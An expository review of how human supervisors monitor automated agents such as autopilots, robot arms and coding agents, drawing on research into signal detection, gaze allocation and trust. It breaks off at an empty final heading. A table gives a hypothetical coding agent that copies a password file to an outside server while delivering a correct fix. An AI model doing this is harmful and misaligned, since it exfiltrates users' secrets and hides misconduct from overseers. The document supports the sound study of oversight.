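# How human supervisors monitor AI agents when the agent's actions are shown late or faintly

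## What a supervisor can see: the goal, the actions and the outcome

In supervisory control, a person sets a task for an automated system, watches the system carry it out and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea for aircraft, power stations and remote manipulators. It applies equally well to a programmer who gives a bug to a language-model agent and reviews what the agent did. The supervisor can monitor the system's goal, its actions and their outcome. Displays often omit the actions, or show them late or faintly. Few experiments have directly tested how this affects supervision, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as steering and laboratory vigilance tasks.

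A supervisor is a person who watches an agent and can intervene, but does not produce its actions. An agent is an automated system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, from an autopilot to a language model with access to a computer. The operator is whoever produces the actions under supervision, whether a pilot or a machine. (Older papers often call the supervisor an operator too, which causes confusion.)

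Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term "supervisory control" to the way a manager deals with staff, who turn the manager's general directions into detailed work and report back in summary. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors, while a person sets the initial conditions, adjusts them now and then and receives information. The broader sense also includes computers that turn a command into detailed motions, or raw data into a tidy display, without acting on feedback. In both cases the supervisor sees the process through the computer and may be unable to tell which kind of control is in use.

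A supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes and learns, then repeats the cycle. In *Automation*, Sheridan puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This makes sense because a person may notice trouble well before knowing its cause. As Sheridan and Hennessy point out, nobody can follow every event in a complex system that acts partly on its own, so somebody has to decide what the display will omit.

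Operating a system gives a person information that watching does not. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) describes two sources of this information. The nervous system keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles, and the hand feels its own position and movement. An operator at a joystick therefore knows the command without looking, whereas a supervisor typically has only a visual display of the goal and the outcome. Drivers rarely get carsick when their passengers do, which Gilbert and colleagues attribute to the driver's ability to anticipate the motion.

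People also catch their own mistakes without help. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with ten possible responses in which participants corrected all their errors without feedback. The brain's electrical response to one's own error peaks about 80 milliseconds after the wrong response, while the comparable response to negative external feedback appears about 250 milliseconds after the feedback. These figures come from people performing a task themselves, and Somon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how people monitor a machine's errors. The results therefore give reason to expect that supervisors are at a disadvantage, but they don't show how large it is.

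### The loop of goal, action and outcome

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a control loop in plain words. There is a desired state, a means of moving the system towards it, and feedback that allows a comparison of the actual state with the desired one. In control notation the goal is the reference r(t), the action is the command u(t) and the outcome is the output y(t). The simplest controller acts in proportion to the gap:

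u(t) = K · (r(t) − y(t))

where K sets how hard it corrects. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, uses U for commands and Y for the measured state, and keeps a separate letter for the true state of the process. A supervisor who reads y off a display is reading an instrument, and instruments can be wrong.

If an autopilot is set to 10,000 feet and the altimeter reads 9,900, the autopilot raises the nose to climb, then reduces the nose-up command as the aircraft nears 10,000 feet. For a robot arm placing a part, the goal r is the position where the part belongs, the actions u are the motor commands, and the outcome y is where the part ends up.

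A coding agent fits the scheme more loosely. Its goal is a sentence such as "fix the crash at login", its actions are tool calls such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test, and its outcome is the changed program. The supervisor can't calculate the gap between r and y by subtraction and has to judge it, with a test suite as a partial substitute.

Any part of the loop can have a fault that doesn't show in the other parts. The examples in the table are invented, except for the autopilot's action fault, which comes from one of Norman's cases.

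| Agent | Fault visible only in the goal | Fault visible only in the actions | Fault visible in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding altitude | The crew selected 11,000 feet; air traffic control cleared 10,000 | The autopilot turns the control wheel further and further to offset a fuel leak, and the aircraft stays level | A downdraught carries the aircraft below the selected altitude despite correct commands |
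| Robot arm placing a part | The program names slot 4; the job calls for slot 5 | The arm sweeps through a space where workers reach in, then places the part exactly | The part slips in the gripper and lands three millimetres off |
| Coding agent fixing a bug | The agent repairs last year's release; the team wanted the current one | The agent copies a password file to an outside server on the way to a clean, correct fix | Every edit looks sensible, but the program now gives wrong totals at month end |

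A control loop with a goal fault still works correctly. The output follows the reference, so a pilot who checks the altimeter against the selected altitude finds that they agree. The pilot can detect the fault only by comparing the selected altitude with something outside the loop, in this case the clearance. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* lists the loss of Korean Airlines flight 007, which Soviet air defences shot down, under "flaw in mode indication". A mode indicator displays the goal, since it shows the crew what the automation is set to do.

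The action fault follows from how a good controller works. Suppose a steady disturbance d pushes the aircraft off balance. A controller that removes all lasting error settles at the action u = −d, which cancels the push and keeps the outcome y at the goal r. Only u then shows the fault. But u is limited, and once d exceeds the largest correction available, y moves away from r.

Norman describes two flights in which an autopilot compensated for a growing problem. In a report filed in 1987, an autopilot at 35,000 feet had been holding the control wheel to the right to balance an aircraft that was losing fuel from one wing. The crew found the leak because the second officer questioned a fuel gauge reading, but by then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit,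 and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. They had too little time to work out the cause. These reports of real supervisors show that an outcome can look normal while the agent's actions indicate a problem, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Late displays and slow agents

Display lag is the time between an event and its appearance on the supervisor's display. Its sources behave differently.

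Transmission adds a delay that may be fairly constant. Sheridan describes a typical gap between the computer beside the supervisor and the computer doing the work, and attributes it to telecommunications limits or one station dividing its time among several machines. A refresh interval adds a delay that varies from event to event. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* deals with a submersible that sent back slow-scan video or sonar, so the picture on shore or ship changed only at intervals. If a frame arrives every 8 seconds and takes 2 seconds to travel, an event shows up between 2 and 10 seconds after it happens, 6 on average. An event that begins and ends between two frames may never appear.

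Summaries written after the fact can produce much longer lags, especially for the earliest actions. If a coding agent deletes a file in minute 3 of a 20-minute task and reports only at the end, the supervisor learns of the deletion about 17 minutes later, provided the summary mentions it. Whether that delay matters depends on the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment when nobody can stop or undo it. A 17-minute delay does no harm if the team keeps a backup of the file, but it is far too long if the agent has sent an email to a customer.

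A slow agent can look exactly like a late display. Suppose a supervisor orders a robot arm to move and sees it move four seconds later. The arm may have waited four seconds, or it may have moved at once and the picture is four seconds old. If the supervisor had pressed stop after three seconds, and the stop command travelled instantly, a slow arm would never have moved, but an arm on a late display would already have been moving for three seconds. The supervisor can't tell which happened from the picture alone, but time stamps made at the arm would show it.

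The process under control can also add delay. In a simulation by Gilbert and colleagues, the modelled operator reacts after 0.14 seconds, and its command sets the speed of the object it steers. The object's position therefore trails a sinusoidal command by a quarter of a cycle. Neither delay comes from the display, so showing u(t) and y(t) promptly would not remove them.

### On the screen and still unnoticed

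Salience is how strongly an item draws the eye through its contrast, colour, size, motion or sudden appearance. Contrast is the difference in brightness between the item and its background, often expressed as a fraction of the background's brightness. On a panel with a brightness of 50 units, grey text at 60 units has a contrast of (60 − 50)/50, or 0.2, and white text at 200 units has a contrast of 3.

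A large or high-contrast signal can still go unnoticed. In the fuel-leak case, the control wheel was large and directly in front of the pilots, but it turned slowly and steadily, and neither pilot noticed it until the second officer had brought up the fuel. Norman imagines the same flight with the first officer flying by hand, who would probably have remarked aloud that he was correcting more and more. The remark would have given the same information as the turning wheel, but with a sudden onset that could catch the pilots' attention. Even a display that moves briskly in plain view may go unused. In the experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, participants reported ignoring the joystick that showed the operator's commands, or finding it distracting.

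In signal detection theory, as *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains it, the evidence for a faint cue varies continuously, with random noise in it, and an observer reports a signal when the evidence passes some criterion. The theory has no separate mental states of detecting and failing to detect. Two supervisors with identical impressions of a flickering grey line may therefore give different answers when asked whether they saw it, because their criteria can differ.

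### Monitoring as signal detection

When a supervisor judges whether an action is faulty, reporting a fault is a hit and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a normal action as faulty is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the standard model, in which the evidence from each event falls on a line. Normal events scatter around one mean and faults around a higher one. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The response criterion is the point on the line above which the observer reports a fault.

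If both scatters are bell-shaped and equally wide, and the criterion lies λ standard deviations above the mean for normal events, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − λ)  and  false-alarm rate = Φ(−λ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Many papers measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two means instead, and write it c, so that c = λ − d′/2 and a neutral observer has c = 0.

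The next table applies the formulas to three imaginary supervisors who each watch 1,000 actions, 100 of them faulty.

| Supervisor | d′ | λ | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear display | 2 | 1 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 |
| Clear display, cautious | 2 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 880 |
| Faint display | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 143 | 757 |

The cautious supervisor and the one with the faint display both catch half the faults. The cautious supervisor sees the faults well but wants more evidence before speaking up. The other needs no more evidence than the first supervisor in the table but receives a weaker signal. Since their hit rates are the same, we need their false alarm rates to distinguish them. The supervisor with the faint display needs a better display, while the cautious one may need different instructions or incentives.

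Skinner and Giesbrecht raise this objection to decades of laboratory research on sustained attention, much of which reports only hit rates. They add that measuring false alarms does not always help, because when observers raise almost none to begin with, the rate can hardly fall, and growing caution looks the same as failing sensitivity. Their argument concerns people watching for rare targets in simple displays, but supervisors of a reliable agent may well be in the same position.

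Rarity also affects how likely a report is to be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were faulty, the first supervisor in the table would have about 8 hits and 157 false alarms, so roughly one report in twenty would be correct. By comparison, the experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used two alarm systems with d′ of 2.6 and 1.05. Half the products they checked were faulty and both systems had a neutral criterion, so their alarms were correct 90 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively.

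### Cues that are accessible, detected and interpreted

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, take the same view of monitoring in a framework that grew out of a research seminar. They ask whether the supervisor can access the relevant cues in time, detects them, and interprets them correctly.

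Display lag is a problem of access in Gaube and colleagues' framework, which lists delayed cues with hidden cues and cues scattered across several systems. Low salience is a problem of detection, as are cluttered interfaces, cues shown too briefly and gaps in training. Interpretation depends on the supervisor's experience and prior beliefs, and on how bad they think the consequences of a mistake or an intervention would be. The framework is a proposal, which Gaube and colleagues tried out as a template for documenting oversight in four fields, including air traffic control and hiring. They did not measure how well any supervisor performed.

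Separating failures to detect a sign from failures to interpret it is a useful way to sort accidents. In the fuel-leak case, the crew could have seen the turned wheel but didn't notice it. A commuter crash on Cape Cod in 1979, also among Norman's cases, looks more like a failure of interpretation. The first officer saw that the approach was too low and said so. The captain, who was incapacitated and possibly dead from a heart attack, did not answer. He rarely answered and often flew low, so the first officer had little reason for alarm.

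Accident investigators compared the crash with a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Those crew members were supervising another person in the same cockpit, with no automation between them.

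## Where supervisors look: goals, outcomes or actions

A supervisor who sees the goal, actions and outcome on three panels can read only one closely at a time. Most of what researchers know about how people divide their gaze comes from experiments in which participants watched moving pointers on instrument dials, with no agent involved. A few recent studies recorded where people look while a robot works.

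### How often people look at a moving dial

In 1964 John Senders, a human factors researcher, published a theory of how often a person must look at an instrument to keep track of it. He based it on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from signal engineering. If the fastest component of a pointer's movement has a frequency of W cycles per second, known as the pointer's bandwidth, someone who reads the pointer at regular intervals must do so at least 2W times a second to reconstruct its path. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz needs one look a second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz needs one look every ten seconds.

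Senders tested this on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz, and a camera filmed the students' eyes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the line that fitted his results:

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44 · W

The correlation was 0.98, and the slope was somewhat above the 2 that the theorem requires. Senders also ran four experiments with six dials, from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz, and five high school students. The relation was again almost perfectly straight, but much flatter:

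looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61 · W

On this line, the fastest dial got 0.47 looks a second, about half the 0.96 the theorem requires. The slowest got 0.20, more than three times the required 0.06. The bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz in each set-up, so the theorem requires a total of 2.4 looks a second. The fitted lines give totals of 3.1 with four dials and 1.8 with six.

Senders suspected that people forget where a slow pointer was and go back to check, which leaves less time for the fast ones. People may also read a pointer's speed along with its position, in which case W looks a second are enough. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this can't explain why the slope differed between four dials and six.

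Their replication used 86 students, seven 90-second videos and the same six bandwidths. The slope was again about 0.6. Senders had not been able to match his films of the eyes to the positions of the pointers, but the new equipment made this possible and showed that people did not look at fixed intervals. How likely they were to look at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed at that moment. Senders had allowed for this, and *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* sets out his "conditional sampling" model beside the periodic one. In a conditional model, a person who has just seen a pointer close to the threshold returns to it sooner than to one far from it.

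This is puzzling because a person would have to know that a pointer is moving fast before looking at it. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, had 33 students watch shortened versions of the same videos. In half of the trials, the students could see only a circular window, wide enough for one dial, that followed their gaze. Without peripheral vision, they no longer distributed their attention effectively. With the full view, they seem to have used peripheral vision to pick up the speed of the other pointers.

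Nobody in these experiments supervised an agent, and each dial showed something closest to an outcome, a state that should stay on one side of a limit. The theory still implies that, in a control loop, a supervisor who looked at displays in proportion to their bandwidth would often look more at the action u(t) than at the outcome y(t). In most loops the goal r(t) seldom changes, and the action often changes faster than the outcome because the process smooths the action's effects. In the simulation by Gilbert and colleagues, the command set an object's speed, so quick back-and-forth movements of the command largely cancelled out in the object's position. For commands of equal size, a swing at 0.48 hertz would move such an object only a sixteenth as far as a swing at 0.03 hertz.

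A coding agent would be an extreme case, with a one-sentence goal, perhaps 200 tool calls and one finished change to the program. Probably few programmers spend nearly all their time watching the tool calls just because those change most often, so rate of change can't be the only thing that matters.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues proposed a broader model called SEEV, after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach an item. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, which is Senders's bandwidth as learned from experience. Value is how important what happens there is, or how much harm missing it could do. People look more at items with high salience, expectancy or value, and less at items that take more effort to reach.

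Researchers have turned these four factors into numbers in different ways. According to Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, the results vary considerably with the choice of factors and of calculation. The example below is invented, both the ratings and the simple rule that combines them:

score = salience − effort + expectancy × value

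Each panel's share of attention is its score divided by the sum of the three scores.

| Panel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 62% |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 23% |
| Action log | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 15% |

The action log changes most often, but it is faint and hard to reach, and this supervisor considers it unimportant. If a designer raises its salience from 1 to 3, its score rises to 4 and its share to 27 per cent. Cutting the effort from 2 to 0, for example by moving the log next to the outcome panel, has the same effect. Raising its value to 3 instead gives a score of 8 and a share of 42 per cent. Raising the value helps more because the rule multiplies value by expectancy, which is already high for the log. The same increase in value would add much less for a panel that rarely changes.

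The exact percentages don't mean much because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all three scores would change the log's original share from 15 to 25 per cent. But the example does illustrate that a supervisor may neglect the actions for different reasons, and that brightening the display addresses only one of them.

Experiments provide evidence for each factor, though most of it comes from dials. Eisma and colleagues found that people's glances came closer to what the theorem requires when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than at the edges, an effect of effort. They also describe three earlier experiments by Fleetwood, each with five participants. In these, the time people spent looking at a dial changed when it flashed, when it earned them more points, and when they had to wait for a dial they had asked to see. The last condition resembles an action log that a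 supervisor must click to open.

Bao and colleagues tested how value affects a supervisor's attention. Fourteen students watched the speeds of four ventilation fans in a simulated subway fire and pressed a key when a fan ran too fast. The experimenters gave each fan an importance V between 0 and 1, and a correct response earned that many points. Their model converts importance into a weight of −ln(1 − V), which grows without limit as V approaches 1, and gives some extra weight to fans of middling importance. With only two panels, of importance 0.9 and 0.5, the model would split attention about 70 to 30, compared with 64 to 36 for the raw importances. The students' attention agreed well with the model. But the students knew exactly how much each fan was worth and earned points accordingly, whereas a programmer supervising a coding agent has to decide unaided whether the tool calls are worth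 reading.

Studies disagree somewhat about how much salience matters. Bao and colleagues cite work by Wickens in which eye-catching features rarely affected skilled people unless the features had a meaning of their own. Eisma and colleagues concluded from the experiment with the window that salience plays a major role. Their participants had only short training, which may account for part of the difference. Salience and meaning were also linked in the dial task, because a fast pointer both catches the eye and is more likely to cross the threshold soon. An action log that flashes with every new line lacks this link, because the flash is the same for harmless and harmful actions.

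### Watching a robot at work

The closest work to a direct study of supervisors is *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), which introduces a tool for recording people's gaze and asking them to explain it. Twelve people without relevant expertise watched eight minutes of video of two mobile robots working in a kitchen, in a living room or in a hallway where they searched for a missing person. Three cameras covered each robot, one on the ceiling, one on its head and one on its gripper. The videos were recordings, so the participants could not intervene. Afterwards they replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained why they had switched from one view to another.

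Zhou and colleagues measured which activities drew people's gaze from one robot to the other by dividing each activity's share of gaze shifts by its share of the time. If a robot spends 10 per cent of the session grasping things and draws 20 per cent of the shifts while doing so, grasping scores 2. Fine gripper movements and actions directed at an object or task scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

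Participants also ranked what had made them shift their gaze. Robot context, meaning what the robot was doing, came first with 28 points out of a possible 36. Visual context got 24 and task context 20. Six of the twelve participants ranked robot context first, four ranked visual context first and two ranked task context first.

These rankings are only weak evidence that people watch actions more than goals. Robot context led visual context by so little that the totals would have tied at 26 if two participants who ranked them next to each other had swapped them. "Robot context" also covers more than actions, because the tool describes robot activity at levels from the robot's overall goal to the position of its joints. Task context may have ranked low because participants lacked information about it. One participant put it lowest because he or she mostly couldn't understand what the robot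 was trying to do. The participants also talked aloud to the robots throughout, at the experimenters' request, which may have changed where they looked.

A more basic difficulty is that a camera shows actions and outcomes in the same place. When a gripper closes on a cup and lifts it, the closing is an action and the raised cup is an outcome, so a supervisor who looks at the gripper could be looking at either.

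The same difficulty affects an experiment on people who controlled a robot themselves. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had participants pick up a fork or spoon and place it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight of them did this with their bare hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a robot arm that they moved directly, and with a robot arm whose movements a second arm copied from a distance. For each attempt, the experimenters measured whether gaze was closer, on average, to the object that mattered at that stage or to the end-effector (the hand or gripper).

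With the pair of arms, gaze was closer to the end-effector in more attempts than with bare hands, both when picking up and when placing. Another eight participants used their own hands but saw the scene through a headset. Their gaze was closer to the end-effector more often when the headset showed the table from above than when it showed their own viewpoint. Gaze moved back towards the objects when the experimenters told people to look at them.

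Ishida and colleagues suggest that people watch a distant gripper because they can't feel where it is. Supervisors can't feel it either, but they may not need to watch it as much as these participants, who were operators and had to guide the gripper to the fork. A supervisor can ignore the gripper for ten seconds and then check where the fork ended up. The pair of arms also introduced a delay, a greater viewing distance and a loss of touch together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

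### Why a reliable agent gets fewer checks

People tend to check a machine less once they have seen it work well. Human factors researchers call this complacency only when people check less than the risk justifies.

Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds a fault if there is one, and a missed fault costs an hour of repairs. Checking an action pays only if the chance of a fault is more than 1 in 60. With an agent that gets 1 action in 20 wrong, the supervisor should check everything. With an agent that gets 1 in 200 wrong, checking everything wastes time. If a missed fault costs ten hours, though, the break-even point moves to 1 in 600, and it makes sense to check the better agent again. (These figures are invented.)

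Carbonell's model of instrument monitoring, which Eisma and colleagues describe, is similar. Each instrument has a risk, which depends on how serious it would be for the instrument to exceed a limit and how likely that is. The likelihood grows while nobody looks, and the best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. A supervisor who follows this policy will look at a reliable agent less often without being complacent. However, the policy needs a good estimate of how often the agent fails, and a supervisor who rarely checks is unlikely to notice when the estimate is out of date. For example, an agent that was right 199 times out of 200 may do worse after a software update.

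The evidence that trust reduces checking is mostly indirect. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reviews laboratory studies in which trust closely followed the reliability of the automation and people used the automation only as far as they trusted it. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Gold in which people who reported more trust monitored less often. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* (Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted an AI teammate more looked at it less in a cooking game. Participants looked back at the agent more often when the game environment was complex and less often when the agent was more versatile. They shared the cooking with the agent, so they had their own tasks to attend to.

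This correlation could arise because trust leads people to look less, or because people who look less see fewer mistakes and so keep their trust. To find out which, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's reliability and count both the checks and the missed faults. Wang and colleagues varied reliability from 50 to 90 per cent in an experiment where ten people judged an agent's alerts. But they aimed to estimate from eye movements whether people's trust was too high or too low, and the participants knew the reliability in advance, whereas the supervisor of a new agent usually doesn't.

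In the one field study of working supervisors, Balfe and colleagues observed 21 British rail signallers who used Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets routes for trains according to the timetable. Over 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, a researcher noted the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring and doing nothing else, although this varied from 16 to 73 per cent. They monitored actively, sitting up, for 21 per cent of the time and passively, sitting back, for 27 per cent. Active spells lasted 13 seconds on average and passive ones 27 seconds. The signallers spent only 9 per cent of the time intervening.

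Most of these sessions ran smoothly, and every participant had used the system for at least five years. Their long experience with capable automation did not stop them from monitoring it, and nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. They may have been more diligent than usual because a researcher was sitting beside them.

The study also found no difference in trust between signallers who monitored more than others at the same workstation and those who monitored less. Signallers who intervened less, however, reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of it. They were also more likely to agree that it gave explicit information about its intended actions, even though it does not indicate which route it will set next, perhaps because they had learned to predict it. The comparison groups had only five to eight people each, so the study could easily have missed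 a moderate link between trust and monitoring.

The study used signallers' postures to measure how much time they gave to the system, but posture doesn't show whether they were watching the timetable, the routes the system was setting or the trains following those routes.

### A look is not proof of attention

Even a precise record of gaze can be interpreted in more than one way. Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing. They used how often pilots looked at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and how long they looked as a measure of how hard it was to read. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that pilots may have looked often at some instruments simply because the pointers moved fast. Eisma and colleagues note that nobody could check this because Fitts and colleagues had not recorded what the instruments showed.

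The same problem arises with a supervisor who keeps looking at an agent's action log. The supervisor may think the log is important, find it confusing, or be reacting to each new line as it appears. They may also look straight at a line and take in nothing useful. Ishida and colleagues cite research on everyday tasks which found that a fixation, a moment when the eye rests on one spot, does not show what a person is thinking or what information they are taking in.

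People can also take in information without looking directly at it. In a 1955 experiment that Eisma and colleagues describe, people could distinguish dial settings 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was 40 degrees from their line of sight. A supervisor could in principle follow a large, coarse display of an agent's actions in the same way. But the unnoticed control wheel in Norman's fuel-leak case shows that we can't assume this will happen.

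Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants in the experiment by Gilbert and colleagues said they had ignored the joystick, but they may not have remembered every glance. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the replay had revived a real memory or produced a false one. Others found it hard to separate what they had thought at the time from what they could work out once they knew how the clip ended.

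A better test would measure both gaze and detection. An experimenter could plant a faulty tool call in an agent's log and record whether the supervisor looked at it and whether they reported it. This would separate supervisors who never looked at the call from those who looked and said nothing. Those who looked and said nothing either missed the fault or judged it acceptable, and a question straight afterwards could help to tell which. The dial experiments already measure detection by having participants press a key when a pointer crosses the threshold. Eisma and colleagues counted a press within half a second of the crossing as a hit. The robot studies recorded gaze but did not score whether anyone caught a robot's mistake.

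### Do supervisors prefer goals or outcomes to actions?

The evidence does not support a general preference for goals or outcomes over actions. If anything, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues favoured what the robots were doing, though this depended on the activity (driving and idling scored low) and perhaps on the setting. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement about which actions drew their gaze was only 0.24 across all participants, but 0.54 to 0.70 within groups of four who watched the same scenario. Each person saw different clips, so these figures are suggestive at best.

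Ishida and colleagues found that how much operators looked at the object rather than the end-effector changed with the stage of the task, the equipment and a simple instruction. This suggests that operators have no strong built-in preference for either.

To find out whether supervisors generally prefer to look at goals, actions or outcomes, an experimenter would have to show each on a separate panel, with all three equally bright, equally easy to reach and changing equally often. None of these studies did that. Real displays are often far from equal. A coding tool, for example, may show the finished change in a large window and hide the tool calls behind a small grey arrow. If programmers then mostly read the finished change, it could be because they care more about outcomes or because the tool calls are harder to notice and open.

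A preference that depends on the task is easier to defend, and the SEEV model would predict it. If people reach into the space where the robot arm moves as it places parts, the arm can injure someone before there is any outcome to inspect, so a supervisor has good reason to watch it move. If the same arm works behind a locked fence, the supervisor can do something else and measure the part afterwards.

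## What supervisors gain from seeing the agent's actions

Watching an agent's actions is worth a supervisor's time only if it adds information that the goal and the outcome don't already provide. Researchers first studied this indirectly by comparing people who steered a system, and so knew the actions, with people who watched an autopilot steer it. In 2024, an experiment at the University of Michigan studied it more directly by letting supervisors see or feel an operator's commands.

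### Steering compared with watching

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, had five students from a flight-training course keep a cursor on a moving target. In some trials the student steered with a joystick, and in others the student watched an autopilot steer. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters tuned the autopilot to track about as accurately as each student did. Occasionally they introduced a fault so that the joystick, which normally set mainly the cursor's speed, set mainly its acceleration. This made the cursor slow to start and stop. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change, and a report within six seconds counted as a hit.

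Each of the five students reported faults sooner, on average, when steering than when watching, but as a group they missed more. Their hit rate was 48 per cent when steering and 69 per cent when watching, with false-alarm rates of 12 and 14 per cent, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.2 for steering and 1.6 for watching. Wickens and Kessel still considered steering the better condition, because on their own measure of accuracy the loss was slight and the gain in speed was large. Adding a second steering task for the other hand made the students worse at detecting faults in both roles, but they were still faster when steering.

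In the earlier experiment, each student alternated between steering and watching, so habits from one role could have carried over to the other. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, avoided this by splitting 18 students into three groups of six. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and a third watched for all six days. In the first three days, the students who steered were faster and more accurate than those who watched. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the gap was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. The watchers did about as well as before, but the students who steered did much better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that, while watching, the students in the earlier experiment had learned to depend on what they saw, and kept doing so when they steered.

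Other experiments conflict on whether people detect faults better when watching or steering. Wickens and Kessel cite one by Young in which people took two to five times as long to detect a fault when watching as when steering. But Ephrath and Curry found the opposite when they tested 15 professional pilots in a landing simulator, as Gawron (2019) describes in *Is Something Wrong?*. The pilots took longer to detect a fault when they were flying the affected axis by hand, and they never missed one when the autopilot was flying it.

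The type of fault may explain some of the disagreement. In the landing simulator, the fault gradually pushed the aircraft off course, and a pilot could correct for this without learning to steer differently. In the cursor experiments, the students had to change how they moved the joystick, which gave them an extra clue to the fault. Gawron also finds it plausible, as Rouse suggested, that steering helps only if it provides clues to the fault and leaves people enough attention to use them. Landing an aircraft by hand with no view of the runway probably leaves little attention for such clues.

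### Agents that compensate and agents that stop acting

The operator's reaction to the fault also affected what the watchers could see. The autopilot in Wickens and Kessel's experiment did not adapt, so the cursor strayed further from the target than when a student was steering, which gave the watchers a larger error to notice. In Young's experiment, people watched another person steer. That person did adapt, which would have kept the error small and may be one reason the watchers took so long. The two experiments differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it is consistent with Norman's fuel-leak case, in which the autopilot's corrections hid the problem.

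An autopilot that stops acting can be hard to detect too, because the aircraft may carry on as before for a while. Gawron describes a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, who introduced autopilot faults into simulated landing approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 faults in which the autopilot stopped acting, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice the first kind of fault and 7.2 seconds to notice the second. A display of the autopilot's commands could have helped, since the commands would have stopped changing immediately. Vreuls and colleagues tested a caution light instead, which reduced misses.

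### Felt movement or practice?

Wickens and Kessel attribute the faster detection to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. A student who adapts to a sluggish cursor has to move the joystick faster and can feel the difference. In the recordings, the students' joystick movements sped up after a fault, before they typically reported it. The faster the joystick was moving 0.6 seconds after the fault, the sooner the report tended to come, although the correlation was modest. Detections while steering built up quickly in the first second or so and then more slowly, whereas detections while watching built up at a steadier rate. This would make sense if the students who steered felt the change first and relied on the visible error later.

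Later experiments only partly support this account. In one that Gawron describes, Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that didn't. They expected people to detect fewer faults without resistance, but this didn't happen. The result is evidence against the idea that people rely on the force they feel, but weaker evidence against the idea that they rely on felt movement, because people can still sense where their hand is when the joystick moves freely. In another experiment, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting faults when they were watching, and a second steering task made them worse when they were steering. This suggests that people who steer get some of their information from their own movements.

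Steering also makes people better at watching afterwards. In the experiment with three groups, students who had steered for three days were better at watching than students with no experience. Students who had watched for three days showed no such improvement, so familiarity with the equipment can't fully explain the benefit. Practice at watching gave students at most a brief advantage when they began to steer. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, conclude that people who have steered rely on different perceptual cues when they watch. These watchers saw only the target and the cursor, so what they had learned by steering must have helped them interpret the outcome.

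The watchers in these experiments supervised a very simple agent and never saw its commands. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of knowing an action from the benefit of producing it. The faults were also all in how the cursor responded, and none involved an autopilot choosing a bad action.

### The Michigan experiment

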